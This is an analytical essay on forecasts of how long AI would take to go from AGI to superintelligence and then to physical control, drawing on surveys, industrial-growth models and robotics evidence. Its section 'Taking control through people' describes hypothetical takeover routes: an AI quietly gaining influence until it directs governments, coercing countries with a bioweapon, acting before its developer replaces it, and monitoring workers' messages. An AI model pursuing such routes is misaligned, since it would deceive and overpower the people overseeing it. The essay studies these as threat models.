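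The median date for weak AGI slipped by eleven months, and whether superintelligence should slip too depends on the reason. If forecasters concluded that AI was progressing more slowly than they had thought, it should. But they may only have realised that no company was in a hurry to enter its best system for an obsolete chatbot prize and test it on a 1980s video game. In that case, their expected date for superintelligence needn't have changed, and the lag should have shrunk by eleven months. Adding the old lag to the new weak AGI date would then put superintelligence almost a year too late.

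The long tail causes an error in the opposite direction, because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. The October forecasts put the middle half of the distribution for weak AGI between April 2026 and May 2031. If we fit smooth curves to the quartiles for weak AGI and for the lag, and treat the two as independent, the probability of superintelligent AI by June 2030 is a little under 40%, and the median arrival date is about 2033. If early arrival of weak AGI strongly tended to come with a short lag, that median would move back towards 2030.

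Another Metaculus forecast also suggests that 2030 is too early. It covers the "first general AI system", which must pass harder tests than weak AGI, including a long adversarial Turing test and assembling a model car from instructions. In October 2025, the median forecast was June 2033. An AI that could do every human task as well as the best humans would pass those tests easily, so it can hardly arrive three years before the first system that passes them. The 2033 median, which conflicts with the sum, came from about 1,800 forecasters, compared with 332 for the lag.

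Weak AGI is also a poor starting point for measuring the takeoff lag. All four tests are fairly narrow, and a system could pass them without being able to run a project, do research or hold down a job. Forecasters therefore can't simply add the 33 months to a date for a stricter kind of AGI.

The endpoint also does not correspond to takeover capability. Karnofsky's millions of human-level AI copies could be dangerous long before any AI could beat a professional footballer. Conversely, an AI could design one excellent football robot without having the millions of ordinary robots it would need to run mines and power stations. May 2031 is therefore at best a rough date for a very broadly capable AI, and showing that such an AI could take over requires a separate argument.

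### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and many take a special interest in AI. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* draws on a different group, 2,778 published AI researchers questioned by the research organization AI Impacts in October 2023. Its starting milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

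*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the wording and results of the three survey questions that bear on the lag. Each participant received only one of them. In two of them, respondents were asked to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to give probabilities for what would happen within two years and within thirty years of its arrival.

| Event after HLMI | Respondents | Median probability within 2 years | Median probability within 30 years |
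|---|---|---|---|
| Global technological improvement speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 298 | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | 282 | 10% | 60% |

The remaining question was about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in a version where AI's own research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought it likely or quite likely that this was broadly correct, 24% thought the chance was about even, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. (The survey used "quite likely" for probabilities above 80%, and "quite unlikely" for 20% or less.)

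So most researchers didn't expect an explosion, but most didn't dismiss one either. Fewer than a quarter chose the lowest category.

The researchers' answers on superintelligence imply a much longer lag than the Metaculus forecasts. A smooth curve through their answers, 10% within two years and 60% within thirty, has a median of about 19 years. A similar curve through the October Metaculus quartiles gives a lag of under two years more than a 40% chance, roughly four times the researchers' 10%.

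The newest edition of the survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article, the survey's 1,580 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 edition. Adding 19 years gives 2061, three decades after the date derived from Metaculus.

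That comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because the researchers' lag starts roughly where the Metaculus lag ends. The researchers start from HLMI, which already does every task better than human workers. The Metaculus lag ends with an AI as good as the best human at every task, which may or may not be slightly more capable than HLMI, depending on whether "human workers" means typical ones. It is better to compare the researchers' 2042 date for HLMI with the 2030 to 2033 that Metaculus forecasters imply for their superintelligent AI. These dates are still about ten years apart, but the disagreement is more about when AI arrives than about how long further progress takes.

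This also means that few people should add the 19 years to get a takeover date. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including soldiering, mining and building power plants, they can probably already take over. The capability for takeover would then arrive at or before HLMI, and what happens in the next thirty years would affect only how badly outmatched humanity is. But AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Machines could be able to do every job in 2042 while people still did most of them, and the forecast would not include the time needed to build enough machines.

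The wording of the superintelligence question also makes the low answers a little surprising. The survey explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a steep fall in price would be enough. Someone who expects the cost of running AI to keep falling quickly should find it fairly likely that machines that already cost less than human workers will be vastly cheaper than them two years later. Respondents may have pictured vastly greater intelligence and given little thought to cost.

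There is good evidence that wording has large effects in these surveys. AI Impacts asked some participants when all occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any of them better and more cheaply than people. The question sounds almost the same as the one about HLMI, but the 2024 respondents gave 2098 instead of 2042. Those 56 years do not measure a lag between doing all tasks and doing all jobs, because different people answered the two questions and both questions concern what is feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts used only one phrasing for the time from HLMI to superintelligence, so nobody knows whether another would also have moved the answer by decades.

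The same review also warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents the people who see the newest systems first, because it found respondents through six academic conferences and journals, where the leading AI companies publish less and less. This probably biases the results in the opposite direction. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded.

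Experts also expected long lags in earlier surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. Researchers now expect HLMI itself much sooner. AI Impacts' median forecast was 2061 in its 2016 survey, 45 years away, but only 18 years away in its latest survey. The 2023 answers still imply a 40% chance that superintelligence takes more than thirty years after HLMI.

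### Sceptics who expect powerful AI this century

Surveys show what people expect but rarely why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, tried to find out why by putting people with opposing views in contact. Its 2022 tournament had found large differences between experts on particular dangers and generalist forecasters. In April and May 2023, FRI recruited 22 people for a follow-up. The journal version of Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) describes that study.

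Eleven of the participants were AI experts who were worried about the technology. The other eleven were sceptical, and most were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The groups debated the question and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

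The sceptics, like the concerned group, considered it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%.

This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people who expect such AI around 2035 and around 2080 could both put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at 90%. Still, the agreement rules out the simplest explanation for the more than hundredfold gap in risk estimates.

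The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much more about what comes next. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Even if powerful AI did not arrive until 2100, the sceptics' date would imply a lag of 350 years.

Nobody can forecast an event that far away to within a century, so 2450 is best read as "not for a very long time, and perhaps never". A forecaster who gives a 45% chance that the event never happens needs to put only another 5% on dates after 2450 to get that median. The question also covers more than a takeover, since people might hand over control willingly. It is still closer to takeover capability than Metaculus's question about football robots or AI Impacts' question about professions.

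The sceptics expected a long lag. Some argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe damage. They also expected a long tail of tasks that would still require humans even after AI could do most cognitive work. The groups also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI and how well society would respond to the danger.

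The groups' forecasts were closer when FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group put most of this probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the most thought-provoking results. The difference in timing matters in practice because, if serious harm is centuries away, people have time to see how AI behaves and correct mistakes, and little reason to slow down now.

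FRI chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent forecasters or experts in general. They also answered in 2023, before AI agents were doing much useful work. But the study is the clearest evidence for Cotra's suspicion that people who accept AGI may remain unworried because they expect a very long wait after it.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a regular panel of AI experts, economists, policy researchers and strong forecasters, but its AGI forecasts give arrival dates without estimating the lag from AGI to superintelligence. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about an AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI exists before 2100.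 Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Those dates assume arrival before 2100, which makes them look earlier than they are. With an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and half of that probability falling before 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40%. A forecaster adding a lag should start from that 40%.

The superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts'. The participants were not the same as in 2023, but superforecasters made up most of the sceptical group then. If superforecasters in general still consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely, it can't be because they think AGI is unusually far off.

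### Estimating a lag that nobody has observed

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and economies. Most of these were answered within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes and researchers could check their accuracy. No one has observed the time from AGI to superintelligence. Casens' question could stay open until 2150, and the oracle question until 2200. A good record on political and economic questions is some evidence of sound general judgement, but no direct evidence that someone can estimate this lag.

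Having many forecasters adds less evidence than it seems to, because averaging works best when people make different mistakes, and people who forecast AI tend to read the same essays and look at the same models. If some of them took their lag from Davidson or from *AI 2027*, the Metaculus median partly repeats those arguments, and treating it as independent support for Lifland's two years would count the same evidence twice. The median's fall from 42 to 30 months between November 2024 and July 2025 also shows how loosely it is tied to evidence, since AI improved a good deal in those eight months but nobody came closer to measuring what happens after AGI.

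The polls can show when a forecaster's confidence is unusual. Researchers gave a 10% chance to superintelligence within two years of HLMI, and Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance to a lag of more than half a century. Someone who assigns less than 1% to either possibility may be right, but needs an argument that most of these respondents haven't accepted. A forecast that includes both possibilities will be very wide, which seems appropriate.

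Someone who can't decide between the Metaculus forecast and the researchers' should convert both to the same milestones, give each a probability and run the calculation with each. Averaging their medians of 3 and 19 years would be worse, because the result, about 11 years, describes neither group's view and the two lags start from different points.

Evidence from the next few years may not bring forecasters' views much closer. The FRI participants searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement, but they expected one of the best to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. Most of the dispute was about what happens once AI is powerful, and by the time anyone can observe that, it may be too late to use the forecast.

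## Growing a robot economy: the time from superintelligence to physical control

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and AI completes its takeover more than two years later. A forecaster who thinks a takeover needs robots and factories has to estimate how long they would take to build.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland why such capable AIs would wait two years, and suspected that some slower process was holding them back. Lifland confirmed that in the story this process is construction. At first the AIs direct people to build robots, which then build factories that make more robots. The United States and China each fear falling behind the other, so both set aside special zones where the automated economy can operate without restrictions. By 2030 the AIs no longer need human help.

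Some people argue that the AIs would have reason to hurry because each year of delay puts a few more galaxies out of reach, but Lifland thinks these are too small a share of the available resources to matter. He also considered the risk of a freak natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, as a possible reason.

The speed of construction mainly affects when a takeover would be complete. If we measure only up to Lifland's point of no return, the lag after superintelligence is about zero.

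### From directed workers to self-copying factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate how fast AI could expand physical production. They expect this expansion to start later and go more slowly than the intelligence explosion. Once a company has trained a powerful AI, it can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to make millions of robots even with a perfect design. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

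In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, AI raises output by directing human workers, without any new robots. Each worker might carry a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI can watch the work and give advice. They estimate that this could double output by bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones. Running every firm as well as the top firms could triple it, and people leaving office jobs for manual work could double it again. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down to 10. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings.

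In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers, including those who make robots. Together, the factories must be able to make all the parts for more robots and factories, but no single robot has to be able to copy itself. The third stage uses much smaller machines, because small things can copy themselves faster. Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually double in number in days or weeks, because fruit flies, which have brains, can do so in days.

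If this stage comes last, it has little effect on the takeover date, since the AIs would already control a huge industry. But Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might develop such machines without first building many robots, and the lag could then be very short.

The tenfold gain from directing workers looks optimistic. The best firms are productive partly because they employ good workers, so multiplying the gain from better firms by the gain from better workers may count some of the same improvement twice. Ten times as much output would also need extra steel and electricity, which better instructions don't supply. In the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, the gain takes only a few years.

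### Why a doubling might take about a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for robots in two ways, and their preferred method compares what American manufacturing produces with the machines and buildings it uses. In 2022 it added value equal to about half that physical capital, so factories that made only more factories and machines could double their stock in about two years. The calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but it also ignores the gain from running factories day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar think is larger. Much better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, which would give a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

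The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would repay that in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories in weeks instead of one or two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about a year.

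The main text puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", which is not quite consistent with the appendix's final estimate of "a few years".

They also expect doublings to get faster as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. In most industries they looked at, production had to double between one and ten times before costs halved. For robots, they guess one to five doublings, after which the next doubling would take half as long.

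In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses much more detailed data. Binder starts with government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. Steelmakers, for example, need ore, electricity and machinery, and machine builders in turn need steel. Binder combines these tables with data on each industry's equipment to estimate how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

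He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year using American production methods from 2017. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. The cost of robots hardly affects the result, since a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor would pay for itself in six weeks. The doubling time depends instead on how long it takes to reproduce all the other machinery. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and extra factories would have no workers.

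In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder changes the production methods to favour growth, for example by using cheaper buildings that don't last as long. This lowers his central estimate to between four and eight months.

The agreement on a year is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit their preferred method to Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, and Binder's work grew out of a project on which Arnscheidt had done much of the early research. The economists Trammell and Korinek support the general idea, though. They find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not.

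Binder's figure is also a maximum, because it is for an economy that already has the right mix of industries and reinvests all its output. If that economy reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

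### From 10 million robots to a billion

The time needed to build a robot workforce depends on the doubling time and on how many doublings there are:

years = doubling time × log₂(final number ÷ starting number)

Going from 10 million robots to 1 billion takes 6.6 doublings. The table shows how long it would take to reach a billion from this and other starting points, all of which are assumptions.

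| Robots at the start | Doublings to 1 billion | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 13.3 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 40 years |
| 1 million | 10 | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| **10 million** | **6.6** | **3.3 years** | **6.6 years** | **20 years** |
| 100 million | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 10 years |

Going from 10 million to a billion takes less time if doublings speed up as Davidson and Hadshar expect. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it takes 4.7 years instead of 6.6. It takes two years if the doubling time halves after every doubling, and 5.8 years if it halves after every five.

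Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, few of which could do much useful work. They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual jobs and demand explodes at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030 factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would need unusually good luck. So the world might take about three years or more to reach the 10 million capable robots in the bold row, and a forecaster who counts from the arrival of superintelligence has to add those years.

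In *AI 2027*, the demand shock that Denain and Rivière imagine comes at the same time as superintelligence, and factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That annual rate is above Denain and Rivière's plausible range for humanoids two years later. The comparison is inexact because the scenario's robots needn't all be humanoid, and because Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human management and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Even so, the scenario relies on superintelligent managers to save at least two years.

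A billion robots is also a high target. If each robot did the work of six labourers, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, a billion would do the work of six billion people. AIs might need far fewer just to keep their own chips and power stations running, and every tenfold cut in the target means 3.3 fewer doublings.

People who expect a slow build-out may disagree with others less about the doubling time than about when the doubling starts. One participant in Asterisk's debate expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots. Starting from 16,000 robots, that is about 13 to 16 doublings of 7.5 to 19 months each. This is close to Binder's range, but the 10 to 20 years begin with a prototype that doesn't exist yet.

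### Gears, power stations and chip factories

Denain and Rivière find that robot production is limited most by the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could make about 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030. They add that robots with very dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers.

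New factories also take time to build. Tesla began trial production of cars at its Shanghai factory eight months after breaking ground. Denain and Rivière expect a robot factory to take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. This gap suggests much of the Western delay isn't physically necessary, so governments or AI managers could remove some of it.

Delays lose more output when the economy is growing fast. If output doubles every ten months, materials tied up in a two-year building project produce nothing for more than two doublings. Binder accounts for this lost output in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, and suggests that robot crews working day and night could finish industrial buildings in three to six months.

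Electricity is harder to expand because it is already a large industry. Binder estimates that generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Total production would also take several years to double for the first time, since today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. This is a problem for Davidson and Hadshar's hope that better-directed workers could raise output tenfold within a few years. Output in Binder's model grows more slowly than that at first, even with full automation, although the model leaves out improvements in management.

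Fuel could slow later doublings. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the world's oil. An economy running on solar and nuclear power instead would double roughly every two years at today's costs, which would lengthen the 6.6 years in the table to about 13.

He is less worried about metals. As miners turn to poorer ores, he expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to require two to three times as much equipment per unit of output. Because mining is a small part of the economy, this would lengthen each doubling by only about eight days. That figure doesn't include the years a company may spend planning a mine and getting permission to dig.

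The dispute over chips is less settled. In the comments on Part 1, one reader argued that chip production could become the main bottleneck, because it is very complex and new factories take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that investors could make up for slow construction by building more plants at once. But he hadn't studied the question in detail, and he acknowledged that a chip shortage might not show up in his data because chips are grouped into a larger industry. More money may not speed up a factory that depends on a few specialised machines, so a chip bottleneck could add years to the takeoff lag.

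Governments could also refuse permits. Binder agrees that regulation would slow deployment but doubts that it could prevent it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another state, and if the United States gave them up, China could soon have far more industry. This is a good reason to doubt that a halt would be permanent, but a weaker reason to doubt a five-year delay, which would double the lag for someone who otherwise expected five years.

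### What wartime conversion shows

Existing factories offer a faster start. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), suggests that converted car factories could be making a billion robots a year within five years, but says it could take much longer. Conversion itself can be quick, as Ford converted a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months. But a billion humanoids a year would need about 2,000 times the current supply of reducers. One of Todd's readers similarly objected that the bottleneck is usually the flow of materials rather than the factories.

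The best-known cases of fast conversion come from wars. Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column shows the doubling time at the later growth rate.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
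| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Small video-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |

Human managers have doubled the output of complicated machines in well under a year, and kept up fast growth for several years. So a doubling time of a year doesn't require anything unprecedented from a superintelligence, at least at first.

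These cases are weaker evidence for the later doublings, because wartime governments moved workers, steel and machine tools out of other industries, and the economy as a whole did not double every few months. Once most car plants make robots, further growth needs new plants, mines and power stations, and Binder's slower figures apply. Conversion is better thought of as increasing the starting number of robots than as shortening every doubling. In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Kokotajlo gave his impression that wartime production of combat aircraft followed the same pattern, rising about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubling each year.

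Wartime growth rates also overstate what robot makers could do under human management. When Denain and Rivière applied these rates to humanoids, they got 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030. They lowered their estimate to 5 to 10 million after considering the factories and parts that production would need.

### Taking control through people

All of this assumes that AIs need their own workforce to take control. Davidson and Hadshar say only that many routes to a takeover involve new physical infrastructure. An AI that controlled a government could rely on people to do the physical work, as human rulers rely on others to grow their food and run their power stations.

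Lifland described this route on AXRP. An AI that escaped from its company would have little computing power, because the leading companies control most of the chips, and people who noticed it might unite against it. If it stayed, it would gain influence by being useful, and within months it might be making nearly all the company's strategic decisions. Officials would then adopt it because colleagues who used it were getting much more done. The AI could end up directing the most powerful people in the world, who could order everyone else to build its robots.

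On this route, the lag after superintelligence could be only a few months, but that depends on people not realising what is happening. In *AI 2027*, the AI could perhaps attempt an open coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still shut it down if they tried. Late 2027 is the point of no return because nobody tries. If takeover capability means being able to overcome human resistance, the AI may not have it until somewhat later, when it has more control over the army and industry.

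Filan pointed out that the route looks less certain if several companies have equally good AIs, since each might advise only part of the government. Lifland thought the government would probably come to trust one AI above the others, but he wasn't sure. If the other AIs were loyal to people, they might also be able to expose the disloyal one.

An AI could coerce people instead of gaining their trust. Lifland mentioned another published scenario, in which an AI releases a biological weapon and gives vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. The AI still needs the survivors' labour, but not an army of robots. He thought this would be harder than staying inside the company, though it might appeal to an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon.

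Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Human workers would have similar power over an AI government until robots could replace them. They could strike or cut the electricity to its data centres, but they would have to organise against a system that could monitor their messages and pay some of them to stay loyal.

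The speed of construction therefore affects the point of no return as well as the final date. Lifland thinks the AIs can wait because the risk that people will take back control is extremely low. If that risk were 1% a year, it would add up to 2% over a two-year build-out but about 18% over 20 years, and the yearly risk might rise as governments change and rival AIs improve. A forecaster who expects robots to double only every three years has less reason to believe that humanity's last chance comes in the same month as superintelligence.

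## Cotra and Lee on when AI could survive without people

An AI government that relied on people to run its power stations would collapse if those people died. Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI is the point at which AI no longer depends on people in this way. In January 2026 she forecast that AI might reach it within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated her in Asterisk and gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never arrive.

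Their even-odds dates are therefore 2036 or earlier for Cotra and about 2076 for Lee. They may not disagree much about when AI will be clever enough. Lee had written on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so most of the 40-year gap seems to be takeoff lag. Cotra's lag is at most about five years, since she told Wiblin in October 2025 that she expected AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s.

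### What the AIs would have to do

Cotra imagines a super-plague that kills every human in early 2036. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their chips, buildings and power supply. They could grow for a while by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies onto the same hardware. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Over longer periods, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

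AIs would have to reach this milestone to survive human extinction, but they could take over earlier if people still did the physical work. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place.

Cotra's forecast includes time for deployment, but she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and an AI company could take over any part of its supply chain that was slow to automate. She calls this an open research problem.

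In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she calls AI "adequate" in a sector if it could keep producing something there without people, even if it did so badly. She expects AI to be adequate at AI research within a couple of years. Adequacy in AI production, the whole chain from mines to data centres, would come later, at roughly the point when AI first becomes self-sufficient. Later still, people would only slow production down, and she thinks AI could trivially take over by then.

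### Whether robots lack brains or bodies

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, but few are very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their software. If she is right, many of these robots could become capable workers once they have better software. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, in which case the useful workforce would have to be built from zero once someone designs a good body.

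Some recent robot failures seem to come from the AI rather than the hardware. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store* describes a test in Shanghai by the manufacturer AgiBot, in which six robots completed 1,730 tasks in a day, including making 147 coffees. Two of the six did badly. The cleaning robot wandered out of the shop after coming across a full bin and failed to return to its place, and the shelf-stacking robot didn't spot products that needed replacing. A person controlling the same robots would probably have avoided both mistakes.

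In a similar example, humanoid robots at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of car wheel bearings, couldn't hold parts steadily at first. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, the robots improved after about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated adjustments to their grip force and software.

Data for training better robot software is scarce. The same article estimates that a general-purpose model needs tens of millions of hours of data from robots interacting with the real world, but only about 500,000 hours are available. More robots would help close the gap. 10,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would record 20 million hours annually. Even clumsy robots could therefore help produce the software that makes later ones useful, if their owners find enough work for them.

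### Hands and touch

Lee is most sceptical about robot hands. He points out that robots can dance, but that picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right amount of force. Roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument.

AI learned to recognise speech and images from huge collections of recordings. Brooks argues that this worked because engineers had already found ways to capture the information that human ears and eyes use. Nobody has done the same for touch. Companies such as Tesla and Figure are training humanoid robots on videos of people's hands, but these videos show only movements, not forces.

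Those forces matter a lot to people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In one experiment Brooks describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he also predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

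Engineers have since made more progress with movement than with touch. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity. But Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says they can't match human sensitivity. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate, mentioned that robots might get round this by combining pressure sensors with infrared and other senses, much as driverless cars supplement cameras with radar.

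Brooks's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that robots could profitably replace human workers than to the claim that AI could become self-sufficient. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match, and an AI economy with plenty of robots might still function if their hands took four times as long. Lee partly agrees, and thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, even if the world's machines had to be redesigned with bigger knobs. Brooks also has a commercial interest in the debate, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who thought humanoids would make such robots obsolete.

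### Robots that wear out

Lee also worries about repairing robot bodies. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and breaks after a few days. A human body can work for decades. Better software may reduce wear, but worn-out motors would still need to be repaired or replaced.

For robots to maintain their own numbers, each must do more work in its lifetime than it takes to replace it:

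hours a robot works before wearing out > hours of robot labour needed to make another

The right-hand side includes the robot's share of mining, making parts and building factories. Suppose that side totals 1,000 hours. A robot that wore out after a week of continuous work would contribute 168 hours, so the population would shrink. One that lasted a year would contribute about 8,800 hours, leaving almost 90% of its time for other work. Repairs can extend a robot's life, but they also use labour.

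There is little public evidence on robots' durability. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a Figure robot at BMW's factory in South Carolina worked for over 1,250 hours in eleven months and loaded 90,000 metal parts. A full-time employee would have worked more hours. The robot did the same operation throughout, in an area BMW had prepared for it. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that BMW's logistics chief, Ulrich Wieland, said in August 2026 that the company's humanoids were "still slower than humans".

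ZhaoFeng's robots succeed more than 98% of the time, according to City News Service. They take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At that speed, a 2% failure rate means a mistake roughly every half hour. That is manageable when people are nearby, but a factory without people would need robots that can also fix the mistakes. According to the article, robots are at least eight years away from doing more technical car-making jobs, such as welding and assembling wiring. Eight years would fall just within Cotra's ten.

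Lee also expects simpler machines to limit demand for humanoids. If a cheap robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of a job, a company may hire a person to carry parts to it instead of buying a robot that walks. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar point about carmakers, calling humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Cotra counts specialised machines as progress too, but Lee thinks companies could keep paying people for a long time to do the last few tasks that still need a person.

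### How fast the numbers are growing

Cotra asked Lee whether they should simply extrapolate production once everyone agreed the robots' bodies were good enough. He accepted that manufacturing tends to follow a predictable curve, but said repair would remain a separate problem.

Production of humanoid robots is growing. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives more than 22,000. A Chinese industry body reported more than 40,000 from China alone but didn't disclose how it counted them, according to 廖 (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

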